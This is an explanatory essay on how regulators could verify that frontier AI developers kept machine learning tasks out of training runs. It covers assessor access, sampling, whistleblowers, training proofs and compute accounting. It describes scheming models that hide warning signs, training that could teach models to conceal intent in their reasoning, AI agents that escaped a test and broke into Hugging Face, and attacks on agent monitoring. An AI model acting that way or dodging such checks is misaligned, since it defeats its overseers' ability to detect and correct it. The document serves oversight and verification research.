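Critics mostly object to the limits on talking to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors may have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI first. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships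 over time.

thezvi welcomes the pilots but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. He adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An exclusion rule would be just such a commitment, so OpenAI would have to agree to a fifth kind of assessment before anyone could verify it.

### The White House accord and Illinois SB 315

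Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. Anthropic describes the relevant clause as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its pilots support its commitments under the accord, which it summarises as "independent assessments of our safety controls".

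On these descriptions, a company could keep the pledge by inviting an auditor to test its security or its monitoring of AI agents, without letting the auditor examine its training mix. The accord would help check an exclusion rule only if a company first adopted the rule as one of its safety controls and then asked the auditor to examine it.

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits, and a company can't simply withdraw a legal duty as it could an invitation. But a yearly audit would work for an exclusion rule only if it covered the training mix as well as the company's policies, and if the company kept its rollouts until the auditor arrived. If a run ended 11 months before the audit and the company had deleted the rollouts to save storage, the auditor might find little more than the finished model and a written summary.

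### Why testing the finished model is too late

Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Apollo's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues for examining the whole training run. A scheming model would escape detection only if it was good at choosing when to misbehave and its testers couldn't follow its reasoning. Early in training, it may be less careful, so an intermediate checkpoint may show warning signs that further training may later hide. Apollo is very uncertain about this, but thinks scheming is likely to be substantially easier to detect during training.

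Evaluators checking an exclusion rule have reason to inspect the training run itself, because the finished weights contain no list of the tasks used in training. Any skill the model has at machine learning could have transferred from other tasks. Asking the model wouldn't settle the question even if it were perfectly honest, because it has no reliable memory of its own training.

Apollo divides assessments of a training run into three kinds. In a checkpoint evaluation, the assessor only tests saved versions of the model. A data inspection covers the environments, the rollouts and any examples the model learned to imitate. In a process review, the developer shares a record of its decisions during the run, such as replacing a faulty grader or adding a dataset, and explains what prompted each one.

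An assessor has to inspect data to check an exclusion rule, and this inspection is also where developers have the most to lose. Apollo separates secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as millions of rollouts, from secrets that a person could pass on in a sentence, such as an algorithm or the source of some training data. A company can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much anyone can copy out. Because an assessor can't forget what they have read, the company has to rely mainly on confidentiality agreements to protect the second kind of secret.

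Apollo therefore suggests three ways for a company to start small, and they suit an exclusion rule unequally:

- The company could share only the training data between two nearby checkpoints. This would reveal nothing about the rest of the run, although it would be more useful if the assessor picked the two checkpoints at random after training had ended.
- The company could open an old run whose secrets have lost most of their value. This would work well, because a breach is still a breach a year later, but by then the model might have been on sale for months.
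- The assessor could write questions for a language model to answer about each training record, and the company could run them and report the scores. The assessor would then need some way to know that the company had run the questions on all the records.

A process review would take little extra work. If the record shows that the developer added a group of tasks in the ninth week to fix a weakness in programming, the assessor knows which tasks to open first.

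METR reached similar conclusions after an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and run classifiers over the training data. These classifiers are language models that answer a set question about each record, such as whether the agent cheated. METR wanted to know whether investigators could trace misbehaviour to specific reinforcement learning runs that had rewarded it.

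An inspector could use the same access to enforce an exclusion rule by checking instead whether the record comes from a machine learning task. METR also mentioned experiments that remove part of the training data to see how the model changes. Those would measure what the forbidden tasks add to the model, not whether the developer used any.

METR asked for more access in October. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. That includes the training code, which would be particularly useful here because it determines which environments a run loads.

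### An inspection step by step

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. "No machine learning task entered this training run" is a good claim to test this way because a single clear counterexample would refute it. Suppose a developer makes that claim about a run with 50,000 tasks, and an inspector has to test it.

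The inspector should use the training code to find where the run loaded its tasks and stored its rollouts, and draw a random sample from those files. The developer will probably offer a folder of tasks that its staff have prepared for the visit, but the inspector should decline it because whoever prepared it could have left things out. The developer should freeze the run's files before the inspector generates the random numbers for the sample, so that nobody knows in advance which tasks to alter.

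The inspector should draw both tasks and rollouts, because a developer can train heavily on a few tasks. In the earlier example, 20 machine learning tasks out of 50,000 accounted for about 2% of the rollouts. An inspector who draws 300 tasks has only about an 11% chance of finding at least one of the 20, compared with over 99% for an inspector who draws 300 rollouts. Drawing tasks works better when the developer used many forbidden tasks but the model attempted each only a few times.

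For each draw, the inspector opens the environment and reads the instruction and the grader. A task titled "speed up the data pipeline" may reward the accuracy of a model at the end of the pipeline. The inspector should also run the grader on a stored rollout to check whether it reproduces the logged score. If it doesn't, the developer may have changed the grader since training. For borderline tasks, the inspector needs the regulator's published decisions.

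Next, the inspector compares the tasks with the run logs in both directions. Tracing a task to the logs shows when and how often the run used it, and tracing the logs back to the tasks shows whether anything is missing. The inspector picks some training steps at random and asks for every rollout that contributed to them. If a step used 512 rollouts and only 480 are in storage, the developer has to explain the other 32. There may be an innocent reason, such as a crash that destroyed files or a filter that removed bad attempts. Apollo Research points out that an assessor who reads rollouts has to know how the developer does this filtering. If the missing rollouts all come from one environment, the inspector should find out what that environment contained.

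No team can read millions of rollouts, so a classifier has to read most of them. METR's experience after the Hugging Face attack gives inspectors reason not to trust the classifier too far. According to Mother Jones, the investigators had six days on site in total and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The inspector can measure how many machine learning tasks the classifier misses by mixing 100 known ones, some disguised, into the records and counting how many it flags. People should then read the flagged records and a random sample of the others.

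### Interviews and whistleblowers

Staff can tell an inspector where to look, and the most useful would be those who buy environments, write graders or schedule training runs. An inspector could ask each of them in private which machine learning environments they have seen at the company and what the company used them for. "For testing" may be an acceptable answer, and the inspector can check it against the logs.

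METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an early version of this method. METR gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a set of statements about the model and its training for the company to confirm or deny. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of the review, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's.

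Follow-up questions were more useful than the interview. One checklist item concerned training pressure on the model's written reasoning, which developers and evaluators read for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards or punishes that reasoning, the model may learn to hide those signs. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's account suggests internal miscommunication rather than deceit. A company can easily be wrong about its own training, so management's sincere statement that the training mix contains no machine learning tasks isn't enough.

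Employees who know about a deliberate breach need a way to report it without going through the company. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic whether anyone had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of relevant violations of its safety policy. But a company can count only the complaints it receives, and an employee who distrusts the company may not complain to it.

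OpenAI's terms would further discourage such an employee. Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation with someone who isn't on the approved list, which would identify the person to OpenAI. thezvi also reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He leaves open whether the company was justified, but thinks the firings may scare others into silence.

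Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This term would do less harm, because if an employee says that a certain run contained machine learning tasks, an inspector with access to the logs can open that run and check. A workable law would therefore give employees a confidential way to reach the inspector, protect them from dismissal, and override any confidentiality agreement that forbids them to talk to the inspector.

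### How many tasks to draw

The formula for checking entries on an environment list also works for tasks drawn from the training system. If 1% of the tasks are excluded ones, the chance that 300 draws include at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the excluded tasks they read, the effective share falls from 1% to 0.8% and the chance falls to about 91%. The share of excluded tasks makes much more difference than the reviewers' skill:

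| Excluded tasks in the system | 300 draws, all recognised | 300 draws, 80% recognised | 3,000 draws, 80% recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (500 of 50,000) | 95% | 91% | Over 99% |
| 0.1% (50 of 50,000) | 26% | 21% | 91% |
| 0.01% (5 of 50,000) | 3% | 2% | 21% |
| None, because the developer kept them elsewhere | 0% | 0% | 0% |

By the same formula, an inspector who reads 300 tasks and finds no excluded ones can say with 95% confidence only that such tasks make up less than about 1% of the total. A collection of 50,000 could still contain nearly 500 machine learning tasks. A clean sample of 3,000 lowers that limit to about 50. Experiments would be needed to find out whether 50 tasks would noticeably improve a model's skill at AI research.

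An inspector is more likely to find excluded tasks by sampling more heavily where they are most likely to be, such as in environments the developer built itself. Suppose that 5,000 of the 50,000 tasks come from in-house teams and that all 50 excluded tasks are among them. If the inspector draws 300 tasks from the whole collection, the chance of finding at least one excluded task is 26%. If all 300 come from the in-house tasks, 1% of which are excluded, the chance rises to 95%. The inspector should still draw some tasks from the rest of the collection, or the developer will learn to hide excluded tasks among the purchased ones.

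To find forbidden training on a separate cluster, an inspector would still need an account of all the company's computing.

### Who chooses the inspector, and what the inspector can publish

Developers choose their own evaluators, and critics consider this the greatest weakness of the current arrangements. Anthropic compares its agreement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, but banks can't choose their regulators. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI often also approves the members of its evaluators' teams.

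For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models and a wide range of private information. Each company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. METR writes that it relies on good working relationships with companies and that it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, but that it stands by its conclusions.

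AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators that no AI company owns or governs, that have no other significant business with the companies, and whose pay does not depend on their findings. It also calls for several evaluating organisations in each company, so that readers can see where they disagree. These conditions would rule out the worst conflicts of interest, but the companies would still choose their evaluators. A regulator could solve that by assigning the inspector. Inspectors would also have less room to soften their findings when checking for excluded tasks than when assessing risk in general, because they either found a task about training an image classifier or didn't.

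A small team is less of a problem for checking this rule than for a full audit, because the number of tasks an inspector needs to sample hardly depends on the size of the collection. If a reviewer takes half an hour per task, 300 tasks take 150 hours, or about four weeks for one person. Six people could read 3,000 in just over six weeks if they did nothing else, although METR's six have a great deal of other work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, which is persuasive for a full audit.

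Small teams can also find serious faults quickly. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. An inspector who found a forbidden task in that time would likewise have proved a violation, but finding none would be much weaker evidence that the developer had complied.

Redactions should do limited damage as long as the inspector can publish how many tasks they drew, how many broke the rule, and how many were in dispute. These numbers reveal no trade secrets, but the contents of a disputed task might, and the company could try to remove them. When Anthropic redacted its own risk report in 2025, it removed details of how it filtered training data and trained its models, which METR agreed were commercially sensitive. thezvi reports that OpenAI is allowed to ask Apollo to redact even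 the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its findings, so readers would at least learn that something was missing.

Inspection is much harder when the developer actively tries to deceive the inspector. When it published its 2025 review, METR said that it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". METR is in a stronger position at Anthropic now because its staff can look up many things they once had to ask for, but their access is roughly that of the company's risk assessment teams. If a developer hid a training run from its own risk assessors, outsiders with the same access probably wouldn't find it either.

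## Proofs about the training run

An inspector who samples a company's files can't be sure that the company kept all of them, but can use the model's weights to check. Training is a long series of updates to the weights. If the declared tasks and rollouts account for the whole change from the starting weights to the finished ones, the run included no undeclared tasks. Researchers have developed three ways to test whether they do: statistical checks on a record of the run, cryptographic proofs that keep the data secret, and repeating the training on other machines. These methods were designed mainly for training on a fixed dataset, and agentic reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model produces its own training data during the run.

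All of these methods rely on commitments. The developer uses a hash function to compute a short code for each file, as with the version fingerprints proposed for the environment list, and submits the code to a regulator or publishes it. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the code.

### Testing a record of the run

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud define a proof-of-training-data as a procedure that an honest developer will very probably pass and a developer who reports a false dataset will very probably fail. Despite the name, they could not prove mathematically that every forgery would fail, so they tested a range of forgeries and called the result an opening proposal.

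The developer gives the assessor a training transcript, which contains the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during the run. The checkpoints divide the run into segments. For their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of the 18,000-step run, which gave 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. They also tested published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

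An assessor could repeat the whole run and compare the results. But a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined, so Choi and colleagues looked for tests that need less.

Their first requirement concerns the random seed, the number from which a computer generates everything in training that is supposed to be random. Here the seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data, and the developer has to compute it from the data:

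*s* = H(H(*d*₁) ∘ H(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ H(*d*ₐ) ∘ *r*)

H is the hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the training examples, and ∘ means joining the codes end to end. The developer chooses *r*, a 32-bit random number, so it can run several experiments on the same data. Changing one character of one example changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order of all the data. A developer that trained on one dataset therefore has no known practical way to invent another that fits the same checkpoints. Other researchers had defeated earlier schemes of this kind, known as proof-of-learning, but Choi and colleagues report that theirs withstands all published attacks.

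The most direct test is re-execution. The assessor loads the checkpoint from the start of a segment, trains on the declared data, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. Small hardware differences mean that even an honest repeat won't match exactly, so the assessor measures the mismatch relative to how far the weights moved:

error = ‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖)

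*W*ᵢ₋₁ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, *W*ᵢ is the one the developer reported at the end, *Ŵ*ᵢ is the assessor's result, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. If both runs moved the weights by 100 units and ended 2 units apart, the error is 2%. The segment passes if the error is below a threshold based on honest repeats. Re-execution takes a lot of compute, so the assessor can do it for only a few segments.

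The assessor can apply a second test to every segment. It relies on memorisation, the tendency of a model to predict text it has recently trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this for an example *d* and a checkpoint *W* as:

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average of *L*(*d*′, *W*) over held-out examples *d*′ − *L*(*d*, *W*)

The loss, *L*, is higher when the model predicts a text badly, and the held-out examples are ones the developer kept out of training. If the average held-out loss is 3.20 and the loss on *d* is 3.05, *M* is the difference, 0.15. The assessor then subtracts the value of *M* at the previous checkpoint. If that was 0.01, memorisation of *d* rose by 0.14 during the segment, which suggests that the model trained on *d* then. In the experiments, average memorisation peaked at the checkpoint right after the model had seen the data and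 then faded. The pattern was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training.

The same measurements can reveal whether the developer skipped some of the data it declared. Suppose the assessor picks a value that 10% of the jumps for held-out examples fall below. If the developer had skipped all the declared data, about 10% of the jumps for declared examples would fall below it too. If only 3% do, the developer skipped at most about 30% of the declared examples (0.03 ÷ 0.10). This matters for an exclusion rule because a developer could try to hide forbidden data by leaving out an equal amount of declared data.

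Running these tests on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% of the computing used for the original training, not counting any re-executed segments.

### How much hidden data escapes

Choi and colleagues caught transcripts that joined checkpoints from two different runs and transcripts with made-up checkpoints in between. They could also detect when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of a segment's data. But the method is weakest at detecting undeclared additions, which is what an exclusion rule depends on.

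The memorisation test can't detect added data, because the assessor doesn't have the hidden examples and so can't measure the model's loss on them. It showed no difference even when the researchers secretly added 50% more data to a segment. The assessor has to look instead for segments in which the weights moved unusually far. The researchers saw such a jump when they added 50% more web text to one segment, and also when they added only 5% more data, taken from GitHub, a code-hosting site. For this run, 5% of a segment is about 25 million tokens.

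Choi and colleagues say that a modest amount of hidden data added to a few segments would go undetected, though they give no exact limit. Re-executing the right segment might still expose it, but the assessor would have no reason to choose that segment. An earlier draft of *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* stated that re-execution could detect even small additions, while the published version limits the claim to significant additions and data of a different kind. In the earlier example of an environment list, 20 heavily repeated machine learning tasks made up about 2% of the rollouts, a smaller share than either addition tested here.

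The method also requires the developer to show the assessor its training data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues left confidentiality to future work.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues apply the idea to training. The developer commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that running a stated training procedure on the dataset produces the model. The assessor can verify this without seeing the data or the weights.

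To make such a proof, the developer expresses the training as a huge set of equations covering every addition and multiplication. It then encodes the numbers so that an error in any equation changes the encoding almost everywhere, and a few random checks will almost certainly expose it. The assessor therefore doesn't need to sample the particular segment where the error occurred. For an exclusion rule, this would catch the small additions that sampling can miss, since an undeclared update anywhere in the declared run would make the equations false.

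The difficulty is that generating a proof takes much longer than training. Garg and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with 1,024 input features on 262,144 records in about one second. The two stages of the proof that they timed took 518 and 3,690 seconds, or about 70 minutes in all. That is roughly 4,200 times as long as the training, and it excludes a preparatory stage that they did not time. The proof was less than 350 MB, and the assessor could check it in under half a minute.

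Later systems handle larger models but are still far from practical for a language model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 18,000 steps, the number in the GPT-2 run above, would take about six months, even though the model is one-twelfth the size of GPT-2.

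Proving takes less computation if the developer trains less of the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) does this with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. It reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per training step and a final proof of 4 to 6 MB that an assessor can check in under 0.2 seconds. Other researchers need to confirm these figures, because the paper is a preprint with long passages on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing. In its design, the developer commits to a manifest of its data sources with quotas, and the proof shows that training stayed within them. A regulator could presumably exclude machine learning tasks by setting their quota to zero.

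*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft, suggests another use. In its example, a bank suspects a company of training on stolen customer records but can't publish the records to prove it. The bank and the company each commit to their data, and an auditor can then check how far the two sets overlap without seeing the contents of either. A regulator could use the same method to check whether a developer's training set included any task from a private collection of known machine learning tasks. However, the method compares individual records, so a developer could probably avoid a match by rewording the task. Sharma tested the method only on linear and logistic regression with up to 23 features, at about 3 seconds per training step. He also notes that the protocol uses two kinds of commitment to the training data and does not enforce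 that both refer to the same data, a gap that remains unsolved.

The most striking proof times of 2026 are for proving a model's test score, which is easier than proving how the model was trained. Liang and colleagues estimate 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the checkpoint's score on them. The estimates are sums of separate timings of the main operations, using artificial data and texts of 512 tokens. The method could help an outsider test a secret model's capabilities, but it can't show whether the model's training included machine learning tasks.

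### Repeating the training on different hardware

The remaining approach, called optimistic verification, takes less computation because an assessor accepts the developer's account unless a repeat of the training contradicts it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a procedure for a customer who pays another company to train a model, but a regulator could also use it.

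The developer and an auditor each run the training and hash each checkpoint to get a code. They then hash the codes in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one code represents the whole run. If the two final codes match, so do all the checkpoints. If the final codes differ, the two sides work down through the pairs to find the first checkpoint where they disagree. For a run with 18,000 checkpoints, this takes about 15 comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it to decide who is right.

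This works only if two honest runs produce exactly the same weights, which they normally don't. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different graphics chips divide large calculations differently, so they add the numbers in a different order. Over thousands of updates, the tiny rounding differences grow until the two models are clearly distinct.

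Srivastava and colleagues have the developer and the auditor calculate with extra precision and round the results to the normal precision, which removes most of the differences between their chips' results. Occasionally a number lies so close to a rounding boundary that the two chips round it differently. The developer therefore logs how it rounded these numbers, and the auditor copies its decisions. This method exactly reproduced the training of an image model with 23 million parameters and the fine-tuning of GPT-2 across three types of NVIDIA chip. Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. The rounding log for GPT-2 took up about 20 MB per step, compared with 2.78 GB for saving the weights each time.

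The auditor still has to repeat the whole run, and Srivastava and colleagues had not adapted the method to training spread over many machines, which is how developers train large models. *Verde* (2025) also criticises the assumption that rounding errors always stay within the extra digits. It instead makes every chip add numbers in the same fixed order, so that they all get identical results.

Other researchers allow small differences rather than eliminating them. *TAO* (2025) sets a tolerance for each type of operation, but covers only running a finished model. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does the same for training. Auditors repeat random parts of a run and compare the gradients, which are the calculated directions and sizes of the changes to the weights. Su and colleagues chose gradients because later steps in an update can shrink a suspicious difference before it reaches the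 weights. They based the tolerance on how much gradients differed between honest runs on ten types of chip. Their method detected every shortcut they tested, such as skipping some of the data, and added only 14.3% to the computing on one language model. They don't claim to catch changes too small to show up in the gradients, and they require the developer to fix the dataset and batch order before training.

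*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) comes closer to what an exclusion rule requires because its system records every update as it happens. Each entry contains fingerprints of the weights before the update, the data, and the weights afterwards. The fingerprint of the weights after one update has to match the fingerprint before the next, so the developer can't insert an undeclared update between them. The system also replays a random sample of updates to check that the declared data produced the change. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, including runs divided among several machines. On a 2-billion-parameter model, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

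An assessor can then ask whether a particular example was in the training data. But Liu and Sharma's method can catch a developer that falsely denies using an example only if the assessor has access to the training data. The fast version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's computers, and they assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable for the research leaderboard they built, but it's a lot to assume about a large AI company with a strong motive to cheat.

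### When the model produces its own data

Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, because nobody knows the data in advance. The developer can commit to its tasks before training, but not to the rollouts, which depend on how the model behaves at each point in the run. The adaptation below is mostly inference from how reinforcement learning works and would need testing.

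Two descriptions of real training systems show how much a developer would have to record. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes training a coding agent with 14,601 task environments. Before training, the developers ran every environment to see whether it worked, marked 6.9% as invalid and froze the list. During training, the system builds each environment from its definition and tests its starting state. The model then works within limits on time and turns, and the system adds the grader only afterwards, so that the model can't tamper with it. A commitment would therefore have to include the environment definitions, instructions, starting tests, graders and limits. The time limit could cause honest disagreements, since a task that finishes on the developer's machine might run out of time on a slower one.

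*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes a system in which one group of machines keeps producing rollouts while another trains the model on those already finished. A rollout may therefore come from a version of the model that is several updates old, though the system limits how old it can be. The record would need to identify the version behind every rollout, and also which rollouts went into each update, because that depends partly on which ones finished first. The tasks come from programs that generate new ones as needed. The developer could commit to such a program and its random seed, but would have to save the tasks themselves if a language model wrote them.

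It would help to check the updates and the rollouts separately. Once the developer has saved a batch of rollouts with their scores, the batch is ordinary training data. Without generating the rollouts again, an assessor can load the weights from before an update, apply the saved batch and compare the result with the developer's next weights, as in the methods above.

The assessor then has to check that the saved rollouts are genuine. Repeating them exactly is almost impossible, because the model chooses each word partly at random, and a tiny numerical difference can change one word and everything after it. But the assessor can repeat the parts that don't involve the model by entering the recorded commands in a sealed environment to see whether the same outputs appear, then running the grader and comparing the scores.

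The assessor can check whether the declared model version generated a rollout by running the text through that version and computing the probability of each word. If a different model generated it, some words will probably have very low probabilities. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* already compares word probabilities between the machines that generate rollouts and those that train on them, so saving these probabilities should take little extra work.

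Live tools are harder to check because an assessor who repeats a March web search in June will get different pages. The assessor has to rely on saved copies, which the developer could have edited, so something outside the developer's control should record the traffic. Vandendriessche and colleagues warn that code running during training could falsify the record, so the recorder would also have to sit outside the containers where the model runs its code.

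The memorisation test would also need rethinking. The model generated the rollouts itself, so it already assigns them fairly high probability before training on them. Training then makes successful rollouts more probable and failed ones less probable, so an assessor might also have to test for increases and decreases separately. Experiments would have to show whether either change is large enough to detect.

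### A protocol for a run with three environments

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,500 software repairs, 1,000 spreadsheet tasks and 500 web research tasks. The run has 1,000 updates, each of which uses 512 rollouts (64 attempts at each of eight tasks). The developer saves a checkpoint every ten updates, which divides the run into 100 segments. A protocol could have four stages:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the starting weights, the training code, the three environments, and all the instructions and graders. It computes the random seed from these files and a number supplied by the regulator, and the seed determines the order in which the tasks begin. Computing a seed from committed data comes from Choi and colleagues, but using it for tasks is an inference.
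2. During training, the developer saves each rollout with its task number, model version, tool outputs, word probabilities and score. It commits to each batch of 512 before the update and to the new weights afterwards. Liu and Sharma have tested this kind of chain for ordinary training, but the additional records for rollouts are an inference.
3. After training, the regulator picks some segments at random. An assessor re-executes the updates in them, which researchers have done for ordinary training. The assessor also takes a sample of the rollouts and repeats the recorded commands, runs the graders and checks the word probabilities. That part is an inference.
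4. The assessor reads the committed tasks and decides whether any of them breaks the rule.

If the training mix will change during the run, the developer could commit in advance to the rule for dropping tasks. It would make an additional, dated commitment to any new tasks before using them.

This protocol should expose the following false statements:

| False statement by the developer | What would expose it | Basis |
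|---|---|---|
| "We used this grader", when the developer replaced the file after training | The file doesn't match its commitment | Standard property of commitments |
| "Web research made up 10% of the rollouts", when it made up 30% | A count of the committed rollouts | Inference |
| "These 512 rollouts produced update 640", when the batch also contained 32 from a machine learning task | Re-executing the update gives different weights | Tested for ordinary training, inference for rollouts |
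| "This rollout passed its tests", when it failed | Running the grader again gives a different score | Inference |
| "The model wrote this rollout after update 638", when a stronger model wrote it | The declared version finds some of the words very unlikely | Inference |
| "This is the model the run produced", when the developer trained it further | The weights don't match the last commitment | Standard property of commitments |

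The third false statement matters most for an exclusion rule and is the hardest to detect. The assessor would have to re-execute the right segment. If the regulator picks five of the 100 segments at random and the forbidden rollouts are all in one, there is a 95% chance of missing them. That segment could hold up to 5,120 forbidden rollouts, or 1% of the run. The regulator could have all the updates re-executed instead, but this would take much more compute. Even then, the 32 extra rollouts would be detectable only if they changed the weights or gradients by more than the normal differences between machines, and only experiments with this kind of training could show whether they do.

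A zero-knowledge version would be harder because the developer would have to prove that the environments and graders had run correctly, as well as proving the updates. That means turning whole software systems into equations, and proving even a single update is already too slow for large models. Until that changes, a regulator is more likely to use zero-knowledge proofs for narrow questions about the committed records, such as whether the declared shares add up.

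### What a valid proof leaves open

A developer could pass all these checks and still have trained on machine learning tasks. A hash function treats an instruction to train an image classifier like any other string of characters. The quotas that Akgül and colleagues propose have the same limitation, because the proof relies on the labels in the manifest. If the developer labels a task about predicting the properties of RNA as biology, the proof can be valid even if the regulator would classify the task as machine learning. Someone who knows the regulator's definition therefore has to read the tasks, so the developer can't keep them entirely secret.

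The proof also starts from whatever weights the developer commits to first. If the developer had used supervised fine-tuning on machine learning rollouts beforehand, the starting weights would already reflect that training, and all the later checks would still pass. The regulator could require an unbroken chain of commitments from the end of pretraining, or from the initial random weights. Each added stage would add records to keep and training to re-execute.

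Further training after the proof would change the weights, so an assessor who can hash the model in use would notice. Customers who reach the model over the internet can't hash it. Liang and colleagues point to earlier systems, zkLLM and zkGPT, that can prove a committed model produced a particular answer. A developer could use them to show that it was still serving the model covered by its earlier proof, though each answer it proved would require extra computing.

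Even a flawless proof about the model a company sells would not reveal a second model that the company trained on machine learning tasks and used privately for AI research. Ruling out such a model would require an account of all the company's computing power.

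## Accounting for computing power to rule out undeclared training

Training a second model in secret still requires chips. If a developer can show what all its chips did over a year, and the declared work used up all their time, they had no time left for an undeclared training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) call this compute accounting. Both papers discuss it for agreements between rival states, but a national regulator could use the same method on a company.

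### How the receipts would add up

Petrie and colleagues propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), in which each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This guarantee processor monitors all the data and instructions that enter or leave the chip. When the chip finishes a piece of work, the guarantee processor signs a receipt recording the inputs, the outputs and the amount of computation. The receipt travels with the result to the next chip, so a finished model has a chain of receipts going back to its random starting weights.

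Guarantee processors can also combine receipts to protect secrets. If three chips contributed 3, 4 and 5 units of calculation to a result, the combined receipt can show the total of 12, or only that it was under 15.

A receipt proves that the developer did something. To support a claim that it did nothing else, the regulator adds up all the receipts and compares the total with the chips' capacity. Suppose a developer runs 57,000 chips for a year, which gives it about 500 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, that computing costs about $1 billion. The receipts might show:

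| Declared work | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 160 million |
| Agentic reinforcement learning | 90 million |
| Research experiments and tests | 60 million |
| Answering customers | 165 million |
| Idle or under repair | 20 million |
| Total | 495 million |

The developer then has to explain the missing 5 million chip-hours, which are 1% of its capacity and worth $10 million. Throwing receipts away would only make the gap larger. Baker and colleagues add that each chip could keep a secure count of the receipts it has issued, so the regulator would know if one was missing.

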